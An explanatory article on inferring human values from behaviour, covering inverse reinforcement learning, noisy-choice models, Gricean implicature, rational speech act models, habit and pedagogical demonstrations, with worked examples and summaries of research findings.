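# Inferring values from human behaviour: telling purposeful acts, signals and habits apart

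## Why one action can support different conclusions about values

Value inference means estimating what a person wants or cares about from their actions, words or choices. People do this to each other all the time, and software does it too. A shopping site estimates a customer's tastes from their purchases, and an AI assistant estimates what a user would like from their last request. The evidence in each case is behaviour, and it is seldom clear from the behaviour alone whether it was a purposeful act, a signal or a habit.

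Suppose a colleague hosts a lunch at a restaurant, and one guest orders the vegetarian dish. He may have wanted only lunch and thought this was the best thing on the menu that day. The order is then an instrumental act, one done to change the world, with no thought for what an observer will conclude. Or perhaps he does not eat meat, knows that the host is planning a dinner next month, and wanted her to notice. The order is then a communicative act, one chosen at least partly to change what an observer believes, although it still gets him his lunch. Or he may always have the vegetarian dish at this restaurant and have ordered it out of habit, before opening the menu.

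The host now has to decide what to cook. If the order was purely instrumental, she has learned about a task goal, meaning what the guest wanted from that one lunch, and he might enjoy lamb next month. If he was telling her something, she has learned about a standing preference, meaning what he wants across many situations, and she should not serve meat even though she has seen only one order. If he was repeating a routine, she can predict with some confidence what he will order at the same restaurant, but she knows much less about what he would enjoy at her home. More than one of these readings can be true, since a guest may like the dish, want the host to notice, and have ordered it a dozen times before.

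### Working back from a choice to what the person wants

To do this kind of reasoning in a program, researchers need to represent how much a person wants each outcome as a number. A reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. In robotics, the outcome is often a whole trajectory, a course of movement from start to finish, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) defines the reward function as a map from trajectories to real numbers. The lunch example only needs a number for each dish.

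Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would best explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the inverse problem to Kalman's 1964 work on recovering an objective from optimal behaviour, which Ng and Russell brought into AI in 2000.

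Nobody can work backwards without some assumption about how wants turn into acts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption the behavioural model, and notes that most current algorithms take people to be either perfectly optimal or optimal in one of two softened senses. The commoner of the softened versions is the noisy-choice rule, which the technical literature calls Boltzmann rationality:

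P(act | reward function) ∝ exp(β × reward of the act)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each act is its value of exp(β × reward) divided by the sum of those values over every act open to the person. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what they most want. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come to choose the best option almost every time. Suppose there are two dishes, and the vegetarian one is worth one unit of reward more to the guest than the lamb. He orders it 73% of the time if β = 1 and 95% of the time if β = 3.

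Jeon and colleagues derive the noisy-choice rule for a person who settles for "good enough", meaning that their choices on average fall within a fixed distance of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the rule adds the least further assumption (in technical terms, it has maximum entropy). *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a different justification, in which the person starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort, set by β, into finding out which option is better. On that account, a low β may mean that the choice of lunch wasn't worth much thought, rather than that the guest was careless.

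Bayes' rule then turns the prediction around:

P(reward function | act) = P(act | reward function) × P(reward function) / P(act)

In words, an observer's belief in a reward function after seeing an act should equal the probability of the act if that reward function were the true one, times the observer's prior belief in it, divided by the overall probability of the act. The host might start out thinking it equally likely that the guest prefers the vegetarian dish by one unit or the lamb by one unit. If she takes β to be 1, his order raises her probability that he prefers the vegetarian dish from 50% to 73%. If she takes β to be 3, it rises to 95%, and if she thinks he picked at random, it should stay at 50%. Her conclusion therefore depends heavily on β, which she cannot observe. Overestimating β seems to be worse than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on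 Learning Rewards* reports, from both experiments and theory, that overestimates are particularly harmful to reward inference, which makes sense because an observer who expects no slips will read every slip as a preference.

She also has to know what he was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues call this the choice set, and they spend much of their paper working out what it is for different kinds of behaviour. Sometimes the set is explicit, as when a researcher shows someone two robot trajectories and asks which is better. Often it is implicit. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit sets are risky because no one observes them directly. If the kitchen had run out of lamb and the host did not know, she would draw a conclusion from an order that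 carried no information.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the noisy-choice rule cannot explain a person's behaviour when the reward is known, no one can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone. This kind of gap between how people behave and how the inference method assumes they behave is called misspecification. A guest who orders with the host's dinner in mind is choosing at least partly for something other than the reward of that lunch. Raising or lowering β does not correct the error, because β only changes how noisily he is assumed to pursue that reward, and he is pursuing a different aim.

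### What an act shows and what a person means by it

The host needs the distinction between natural and nonnatural meaning that the philosopher Paul Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957). "Those spots mean measles" is an example of natural meaning. Nobody means anything by the spots, and the sentence is true only if the patient has measles. "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" is an example of nonnatural meaning, because somebody meant something by the rings. That sentence can be correct even if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is half empty.

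Telling someone something is harder to distinguish from merely giving them evidence of it than it looks. A learned association between an act and what it indicates is not enough. People put on tail coats before going to a dance, so onlookers can infer where a man is going when he puts one on, but he isn't telling them. Intending someone to form a belief is not enough either. Grice imagines leaving B's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect B, but no one would say that the handkerchief, or leaving it there, meant that B was guilty. Even making the intention obvious is not enough. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but he is letting her know rather than telling her.

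Grice bases his solution on a comparison between a photograph and a drawing. If I show Mr. X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs. X, he will grow suspicious whatever he thinks of my motives, just as he would if he had found it lying about. A drawing of the same scene would persuade him only if he thought I was informing him rather than doodling. So a person means something by an act, in the nonnatural sense, when they intend it to affect an audience and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. A policeman who stops a car by waving means something in this sense, but one who stops it by standing in front of it does not.

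The vegetarian order may or may not meet Grice's standard for meaning something. If the host sees it only as a choice of lunch, it is weak evidence and moves her from 50% to 73%, as above. If she realises that the guest wanted her to know, she becomes much more confident because she recognises his intention, as Grice requires. But a guest who orders the dish to seem virtuous, and would be embarrassed if she guessed this, resembles the man with the handkerchief. By Grice's standard, he has not meant anything. His order is still a communicative act as defined earlier, because he chose it for its effect on her beliefs, and she would be wrong to treat it as evidence of his taste in food. Value inference therefore needs a wider category than Grice's.

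Grice's other contribution concerns what people convey without saying it, which he called implicature. A listener works it out by asking why the speaker chose those words. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people in a conversation generally expect each other to cooperate by giving as much information as the purpose requires, saying what they believe and have evidence for, and being relevant and clear. His best-known example is a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter praises the student's English and regular attendance at tutorials but says nothing else. The reader reasons that the writer taught this student and so could have said more, that he knows more is wanted, and that he would not have written at all if he meant to be unhelpful. The reader concludes that the writer thinks the student is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to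 put it on paper.

*Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes a simpler example from John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1867 that a man who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all. The words do not mean that, but the speaker would most likely have said "all" if it were true. Mill noted that this holds only if the speaker knew whether those were all the children. Such inferences are also easy to cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of a speaker who says "Some athletes smoke" and can then add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction. The guest can cancel an inference in the same way by remarking that he had steak the night before.

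Grice thought this also applied to acts without words. He described talk as one variety of purposive behaviour, and gave the example of someone helping him mend a car: if he needs four screws, he expects to be handed four, not two or six. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, tested the idea in six online experiments with 231 American adults. A cartoon animal stood between two tables. One table held a single unfamiliar toy, and the other held a toy of the same kind plus a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys and asked for something. If it had wanted the duplicated toy, it could have made this clear by turning to the table that held only that toy, so the sensible guess is that it wanted the other one. In the first experiment participants made that guess in about 80% of trials, and it hardly mattered whether the animal spoke,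 pointed or only looked.

Bohn and Frank then varied whether the animal had turned on purpose. When a tornado picked it up, spun it round and dropped it facing the same table, participants chose the expected toy in 53% of trials, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 80% when it turned by itself. When a bell or a second animal had drawn its attention, they chose that toy in 59% and 64% of trials, but the differences from the deliberate turn were not statistically reliable. The results are decent evidence that people ask whether an act was deliberate before they look for a message in it. The host's problem is quite different, though, because a line of text in the first experiment told participants that the animal wanted a toy, so they never had to work out whether it was making a request.

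The *Implicature* entry also lists standing objections to Grice's theory. The theory's principles predict implicatures that do not arise, they often do not identify a single one, and speakers frequently have goals besides informing, such as being polite over lunch.

### Putting numbers on the listener's reasoning

The rational speech act model, introduced by Frank and Goodman in 2012, turns Grice's informal reasoning into a calculation. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the model in three layers. The bottom layer is a literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. The next is a speaker, who chooses words by considering what the literal listener would conclude from them. The top layer is a pragmatic listener, who hears the words and infers what such a speaker had in mind.

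*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says, "I ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator." Suppose there are two possibilities, equally likely beforehand, that the friend ate part of the pizza or all of it, and that the friend can say only "some" or "all".

"Some of the pizza is gone" is true whether part or all of it is gone, so the literal listener who hears "some" gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If the listener hears "all" instead, they give probability 1 to the whole pizza being gone.

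The speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to how strongly it would lead the literal listener to believe the truth. If the friend ate everything, that belief is 1 for "all" and 1/2 for "some", so the friend says "all" two times in three and "some" one time in three. If the friend ate only part, "all" would be false, so the friend always says "some".

The pragmatic listener hears "some" and applies Bayes' rule. The probability that only part was eaten and the friend says "some" is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The probability that all was eaten and the friend says "some" is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The first is three quarters of the total, so the listener gives "not all" a probability of 3/4. The literal meaning of "some" would support only 1/2, but the listener also considers what else the friend could have said.

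The speaker's rule is the noisy-choice rule in different clothes. In full, Scontras and colleagues write it as

P(words | truth) ∝ exp(α × [log of the literal listener's belief in the truth − cost of the words])

where α (alpha) does the work that β did before and the bracket takes the place of reward. The pizza calculation sets α to 1 and the cost to zero. Raise α to 4 and the friend who finished the pizza says "some" only one time in 17, so the pragmatic listener becomes about 94% sure that some is left.

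The answer also depends on other assumptions. If the friend is known for clearing the refrigerator, and the listener starts out 90% sure the pizza is gone, then hearing "some" (with the speaker's one in three unchanged) raises the probability of "not all" from 10% to 25%, and the listener should still expect an empty box. In *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, Degen (2023) works through a version with four cookies instead of one pizza. "Some" is now a vaguer description of the case where all four are gone, so a speaker in that case uses it only one time in five. On her assumptions, the listener ends up 15/16 sure that at least one cookie remains. What the speaker knows matters too, as Mill said it would. In *Knowledge and implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller built the speaker's knowledge into the model, which predicts that the listener's interpretation will change with what the speaker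 knows.

*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the model's literal listener has no useful role in Grice's own account of how a hearer works out an implicature. Degen more or less grants this about real people, describing the literal listener as a "dummy" component that ties the calculation to the meanings of words. The objection probably has less force when the evidence is an action, because people do act with no audience in mind, for example when eating alone. Ho and colleagues start their model with such an actor, then add a layer in which the actor plans to inform an observer.

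The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a complaint about α that is harder to answer. In *RSA models of scalar implicature*, he notes that researchers usually tune α until the model fits the data. This looks "terribly dodgy" to him, mainly because it seems to require an independent measure of how much people care about outcomes. β has the same problem. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities in the noisy-choice rule unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether a guest cares a great deal and chooses sloppily or cares little and chooses carefully.

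### Habit, and the order of the job

A habit is a response that a familiar setting triggers because the person has often repeated it there. It can occur even if the person no longer wants the result. Suppose habit leads the guest to order the vegetarian dish 19 times in 20, whatever he would now prefer. The order is then equally likely under both of the host's hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves her at 50%, where she began. An observer who treated five such orders as fresh choices, with β at 1, would end up more than 99% sure that the guest prefers the dish.

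All three readings of the lunch use the same Bayes' rule, but they differ in how probable they take the act to be given what the person wants. Most of the work in value inference goes into getting that probability right. A system first needs a sound way to read an act as a means to an end, since the communicative reading builds on it. It can then interpret demonstrations that people perform in order to teach. People rarely say whether an act is meant to communicate, so the system also has to judge this, and it needs a default for when it cannot tell. Instructions pose a similar problem, because someone who asks for a vegetarian recipe has set a task goal but may not have revealed a standing preference. The system must also allow for habit and handle the special case of recommender logs, where users who know that a system learns from their clicks may click in order to steer it. Finally, an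 assistant that has finished a task must decide what to remember, because a wrong note about one lunch can affect every later suggestion.

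## Reading an action as a means to an end

When someone orders a salad for lunch, what an observer can conclude about her tastes depends on what else she could have ordered, as with the vegetarian dish in the last section. It also depends on what she believed about the alternatives and whether an allergy or a tight budget kept her from choosing them.

Suppose the menu offers a salad and a burger, and the observer thinks it equally likely that she prefers the salad by two units of reward or the burger by two. With β = 1, the noisy-choice rule gives her a probability of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.88 of ordering the salad if she prefers it, and 0.12 if she prefers the burger. If she orders the salad, his belief that she prefers it rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the salad is the only dish on offer, she orders it with probability 1 whichever dish she prefers, so his belief should stay at 0.5.

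Her beliefs matter as much as the real menu. Suppose the kitchen does have burgers, but the observer thinks there is an even chance that she believed they had sold out. She would then order the salad with probability 0.94 if she prefers it and 0.56 if she doesn't, so his belief that she prefers it should rise only to 0.63. Constraints are slightly different, because some remove an option and others change its value. An allergy takes the burger off her menu. A high price leaves it there, but her order then shows whether she prefers the salad to the burger at that price, which doesn't depend only on her taste in food.

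### Treating other behaviour as a choice

Jeon and colleagues extend this reasoning beyond menus by treating almost any behaviour as a "reward-rational choice", meaning an approximately best choice from a set of options. When someone chooses lunch, the options are also the outcomes, but this often isn't true when someone interacts with a robot, since nobody wants to press an off switch for its own sake. The observer therefore needs both the choice set and a "grounding function", which translates each option into the robot behaviour it stands for. The observer can then use the noisy-choice rule to compare the rewards of those behaviours.

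| What the person does | What they could have done | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two robot paths | Pick either path | The path itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Show any possible path | The path itself |
| Pushes a moving robot arm | Push it by any amount in any direction | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or leave it alone | Staying still from then on, or finishing the planned path |
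| Praises or scolds the robot | Praise or scold | The path the robot took, or the path the person had expected |

The entry for scolding reflects experiments in which people judged a robot against their expectations rather than on an absolute scale. Jeon and colleagues also apply the idea to the state of a room. If a carpet beside a paved path is pristine, people have probably been taking care not to walk on it, and a robot that has never seen them avoid it can infer that it should keep off too.

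What a robot can learn from a person's choice of path depends on which other paths she could have chosen. In one example, a robot has to cross a room to a goal without going over a rug. If a person is shown two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that avoiding the rug matters but learns nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates that same path unprompted, the robot also learns that reaching the goal matters, because she could have stopped short of it.

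A person's choice between kinds of feedback is also informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot heading for a goal near a patch of lava, with a person who could either push it onto a new path or switch it off. In one layout, every available push sent the robot through lava, so switching it off was better. A robot that took account of the rejected pushes became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, pushing was better, and the robot could infer from the push that reaching the goal mattered, because the person could have switched it off instead.

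A robot can learn from a person's choice of feedback type only if the person chooses with some care. When the simulated person picked a type at random but the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, the robot's beliefs about the reward became badly wrong. If the person was even moderately careful, misjudging how careful they were did little harm. Real users may well press the off switch because it is the only control they remember, so a system probably needs some evidence about how a user chooses before it infers much from the choice.

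### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

So far the observer has assumed that the diner tends to choose what she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what he could learn without any such assumption. They separate a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Even if the observer knew her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, he could not recover her reward function.

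The noisy-choice rule gives a small example. Suppose one diner prefers the salad by two units and has a β of 1, so she orders it 88% of the time. Another prefers the burger by two units but has a β of −1, so she tends to choose what she likes least. She also orders the salad 88% of the time. Reversing the sign of both the reward and β leaves every probability unchanged, so an observer can't tell the two women apart by watching more lunches, at this restaurant or any other.

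The general result has a one-line proof. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a possible planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Together, the planner and reward function fit everything the observer has seen. Perhaps the diner wants nothing and just does what she does, or perhaps she wants to perform each act that she performs. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever an assistant does on her behalf, the assistant's shortfall is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

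Most of the paper is an argument that an observer can't rule out these explanations, silly as they seem, by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the diner's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so the pair can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. "She wants nothing and does this" adds almost nothing to such a description, so it is close to the minimum length. And whatever the true pair is, a pair in which she has the opposite wants and pursues them backwards is only slightly longer.

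The sensible explanation, by contrast, is likely to be long. It has to include how strongly each bias affects her, for example why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and they label it a conjecture. They also acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that the true pair would be the shortest in some contrived language. Simplicity could therefore favour the right answer, but only if someone had built that answer into the language beforehand.

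The paper also gives a more realistic example than the mirror-image diner. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has one particular pair of cards. The odds heavily favour her, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be trusting the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the pair. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but either one explains her call when combined with a reasonable way of guessing who will win.

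Most people would settle the matter by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because people already assume so much about one another. They call these assumptions "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and an observer cannot derive them from the observations. One such assumption is that β is positive, which rules out the diner who chooses against her own wants. Another is that the observer already knows what a person wants in some situations and can see there how she pursues it. The result is therefore mainly a problem for anyone who hopes that enough data will make assumptions unnecessary.

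### What small errors in the behavioural model can do

If an observer can't avoid assuming some model of behaviour, he needs to know how accurate it has to be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly but has the wrong model of how it arises from her wants. They work out which errors in the model still allow him to infer her wants correctly.

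An observer who assumes that people behave optimally has no guarantee that his inferences are right if that assumption is wrong in any way. An observer who uses the noisy-choice rule will correctly identify a person's best policies as long as her most likely act in each situation is her best one, even if the probabilities of her other acts don't follow the rule. But he is sure to rank all her policies correctly only if he is wrong about nothing except β. The full ranking matters to an assistant that can't deliver the best outcome and has to choose among the rest.

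It is surprising that a wrong β is harmless here, since the last section reported that overestimating it is particularly damaging. The two findings are probably compatible. If an observer knows the whole policy, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves their order unchanged. But an observer who has seen only one lunch choice needs β to work out how much that choice should change his mind.

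The 2023 results classify an inferred reward function only as equivalent to the true one or not, so they don't distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate guessed at the time that a slightly wrong model would "presumably" yield a similar ranking of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) checks this using a distance between reward functions and finds that a similar ranking is not guaranteed. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank every policy the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and it is close to 0.5 for almost all pairs.

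In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the noisy-choice rule, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can put the inferred reward function almost as far as possible from the true one. In the lunch example, a diner who prefers the salad by 0.02 units orders it 50.5% of the time, and one who prefers the burger by 0.02 orders the salad 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out such faint preferences doesn't remove the problem, because among reward functions of any fixed size, some pairs still produce nearly identical behaviour while ranking policies very differently.

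Assuming the wrong discount factor, which is how much a person values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, is just as dangerous. Suppose someone can walk straight home or stop at a bakery on the way, and that under one reward function she gains 90 units on reaching the bakery and loses 100 on the walk home from it. If her factor is 0.9, the detour is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so nobody could learn of either amount by watching her. At a factor of 0.95, the detour is worth −5. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, it would still be worth 0 at 0.9 but −5,000 at 0.95. An observer with a slightly wrong factor can therefore find a reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly but ranks her plans wrongly, with amounts large enough to outweigh everything else she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, no error in the factor is small enough to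 guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, which is about what the observer could expect from picking a reward function at random.

The same is true if he misunderstands how the world works. On a slippery floor, a step to the right can land straight to the right or on either diagonal, each with probability 1/3. A reward function that gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal averages 1 per step, the same as one that gives 1 for all three outcomes. Someone who walks to the right on that floor could have either reward function. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first gives −1 for stepping right and the second gives 1.

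These are worst-case theorems, and some of their reward functions are bizarre, such as one in which a person gains 90,000 units of joy by reaching a bakery and loses 100,000 by leaving. Skalse and Abate accept that considering only plausible reward functions might remove many of the bad cases, provided that the true one is still among them. The theorems show that an inferred reward function can fit a person's behaviour well and still be far from the true one, but they do not show that ordinary errors usually ruin an inference. The inputs are also uncertain in practice, since published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that a wrong choice set can be catastrophic in some cases.

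### Learning people's biases, and learning from them

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an error that is easy to recognise in other people. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who treats this as random noise cannot tell that she underestimated the work. One who wrongly thinks she overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody would want an assistant to act on such a conclusion by deleting a draft so that its author could enjoy writing it again.

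Shah et al. (2019) tried to avoid assuming a particular bias by learning the planner from data. They trained a neural network to predict how a person would move, given a map and a reward function. They then used the network to search for the reward function that best explained new behaviour. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of those tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they trained the network on optimal behaviour before training it on the person's.

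They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around small grids. Some were perfectly rational, others were short-sighted or overconfident, and half were also noisy. They scored each method by the share of the available reward an assistant would earn for the person by acting on the inferred reward function. Assuming that everyone was optimal earned 67.0% on average, and assuming noisy choice earned 79.7%. Learning the planner earned 89.5% when the observer knew some of the rewards and 86.4% when the observer knew none.

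Shah and colleagues were nonetheless lukewarm about the approach, because the network planned poorly. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1%, against about 87% for the learned planners. They concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results seem more favourable to learning. The exact algorithm did very well with most of the simulated people whose behaviour had no noise, even biased ones, but it earned under 9% with two of the noisy types and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve. Real people are noisy, so the learned planners may be the better choice.

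The most telling result came from a version that learned the planner and the rewards together without starting from optimal behaviour. When the simulated person was optimal, it predicted 72.4% of her moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that did start from optimal behaviour. But acting on the reward function it inferred earned only 2.6% of the available reward, compared with 88.5% for the other version. This is an experimental example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the version that best predicted what the person would do was nearly useless for working out what she wanted.

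*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that irrational people can be easier to learn from than rational ones, if the observer knows how they are irrational. In one example, a driver approaches slower traffic. A rational driver does the same thing whether she likes to go fast or slow, so an observer can't tell from her driving which she prefers. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who doesn't care for it merges and stays in lane. Behaviour is informative to the extent that it varies with what the person wants, and some biases make it vary more.

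Ordinary noise in choices can have this effect. A perfectly rational diner orders the salad every time, whether she prefers it by one unit or by two. A diner with a β of 1 orders it 73% of the time if she prefers it by one unit and 88% of the time if she prefers it by two, so an observer who knows her β can estimate the strength of her preference from enough lunches. Chan and colleagues prove that noisy choice can be more informative than perfect rationality by an arbitrarily large margin.

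They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses, there was at least one level of severity at which a correctly informed observer learned more than he would have from a rational person. This test is fairly generous because it picks the best level for each kind, and many other levels made inference worse. An observer who instead treated a biased person as merely noisy could end up further from the truth than if he had ignored her behaviour.

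An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong severity could still do better than one who assumed noise. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems, perhaps partly because a list of 64 candidates leaves little room for the strange reward functions that cause the worst failures. However, all of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that to score an inference about a real person, an experimenter would need to know that person's true reward function, and could learn it only from the person's actions or words, using some assumption about their biases.

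## Reading a demonstration that was meant to teach

The people in the last section all acted as if nobody was watching, but someone who knows that an observer is learning from her may act differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook on her own works as efficiently as she can while keeping the raw meat away from other food. If a novice is watching, she might make sure he sees her wash her hands thoroughly, so he learns that raw chicken mustn't touch anything else. A literal observer, who reads every act as instrumental, can only explain the extra washing as a mistake or a preference for clean hands, while a pragmatic observer can learn the rule because he reads her acts as chosen to inform him.

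The difference is easier to calculate in the example of a walk through a park. The walker can cross on the grass or on the pavement beside it. The observer thinks the grass is equally likely to be permitted or forbidden, where "forbidden" means that the reward function has a large penalty for stepping on the grass. The walker never steps on forbidden grass. If the grass is permitted, she has no preference, so when she isn't teaching anyone she takes each route half the time.

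The observer sees her take the pavement. If he reads this literally, the probability that the grass is forbidden and she takes the pavement is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The probability that it is permitted and she takes the pavement is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. His belief that the grass is forbidden should therefore rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

Now suppose she is trying to teach him which surfaces are allowed. If the grass were permitted, she would always walk on it, because that would show him it was allowed. If she takes the pavement instead, an observer who knows this can be certain that the grass is forbidden. A literal observer would need to see her take the pavement five times to be 97% sure.

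### Planning over an observer's beliefs

To model the teaching walker, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, treat the observer's beliefs as one more thing that her actions change. Each step she takes is worth

task reward + κ × (observer's belief in the true reward function after the step − his belief before it)

The observer in this formula is literal. κ (kappa) measures how much the demonstrator cares about informing him, compared with getting the task done. If κ is zero, she acts as though he weren't there. If it is large, she will accept a worse route or a slower job to teach him. She plans ahead, so she may take an uninformative step to reach a place where she can show him something.

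The model has four layers, each of which reasons about the one before.

| Layer | Whom they have in mind | What they do or conclude in the park |
|---|---|---|
| Literal actor | Nobody | Takes permitted grass half the time, and forbidden grass never |
| Literal observer | A literal actor | On seeing her take the pavement, believes with probability 2/3 that the grass is forbidden |
| Informing actor | A literal observer | Takes permitted grass every time |
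| Pragmatic observer | An informing actor | On seeing her take the pavement, is certain that the grass is forbidden |

The formula explains why the informing actor always takes permitted grass. Walking on it would raise the literal observer's belief in "permitted" from 1/2 to 1, which is worth κ/2 to her. Taking the pavement would lower that belief to 1/3, a loss of κ/6. The grass is therefore better by 2κ/3, and since the two routes are otherwise equal, she chooses it whenever κ is positive. The same reasoning let a listener infer "not all" from "some" in the pizza example, but here it starts from ordinary purposeful action instead of dictionary meaning.

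The pragmatic observer's certainty depends on the walker choosing perfectly. Suppose she instead follows the noisy-choice rule with β = 1 but still never steps on forbidden grass. If κ is 1, she takes permitted grass only 66% of the time, and an observer who sees her on the pavement should be 75% sure that the grass is forbidden. If κ is 6, both figures rise to 98%. So the observer has to estimate whether she is teaching and how keen she is to teach.

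The observer also has to know how unpleasant teaching would be for the walker. Suppose the permitted grass is wet, which makes walking on it one unit worse for her, and the observer doesn't know this. She will walk on it only if 2κ/3 is greater than 1, so a mildly helpful walker with a κ of 1 keeps to the pavement. An observer who expects her to teach however unpleasant it is will wrongly conclude that the grass is forbidden.

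The formula rewards the demonstrator for changes in the observer's belief. If she values early and late changes equally, they add up to his final belief minus his starting belief, so she can't gain by confusing him and then correcting him. Repeating herself can still be worthwhile, because a literal observer allows for mistakes and may need to see her step on a safe surface more than once before he is convinced.

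In the 2016 version of the model, the demonstrator chose a whole path at once, favouring paths that would lead a literal observer to the right answer. Ho and colleagues compare this to choosing examples of even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit the concept, but a learner who saw only the first would probably think the concept was "the number 2". The later version adds the task reward, so it can represent someone who weighs teaching the observer against doing well at the task.

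### What people do when asked to show

The main test of the model used a computer game in which players moved a marker across a grid of orange, purple and blue tiles to a yellow goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Players knew which colours were safe and played one round with each reward function. Players in the Do group only earned points for themselves. Players in the Show group also earned points, but knew that another person would watch their moves and then have to apply what the moves taught them on a different grid. The better that person did, the larger the player's bonus. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people and analysed data from 58, with 29 in each group.

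The Do players mostly took efficient routes. The Show players stepped on more coloured tiles and a wider mix of colours, with an average entropy (a measure of variety) of 0.50, compared with 0.39 for the Do players. When two colours were safe, an efficient player might cross only one on the way to the goal, while a player who was showing had a reason to visit both. Some Show players also went back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours, which did not help them reach the goal.

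The colours matter to the design because they give the demonstrator something to teach that applies to other grids. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues point out that a demonstrator who has only the present activity to teach does best to perform it normally and let the learner copy. Showing should differ from doing when the lesson applies elsewhere. A detour made for an observer's benefit is therefore likely to reveal something about a standing preference, such as avoiding orange tiles on any grid, as well as the goal of reaching this yellow square.

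People don't follow this logic strictly, though. In another of the 2016 experiments, with 59 people, the only thing to convey was which of three squares was the goal, and arriving at the square would have made that obvious. Yet for the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the Show players took the more revealing approach in 1.8 of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.1 for the Do players. On the way to the third goal, the Show players swerved more often than the Do players, which the model did not predict. They may have cared how soon the observer would know, or they may have been making it obvious that they were showing something.

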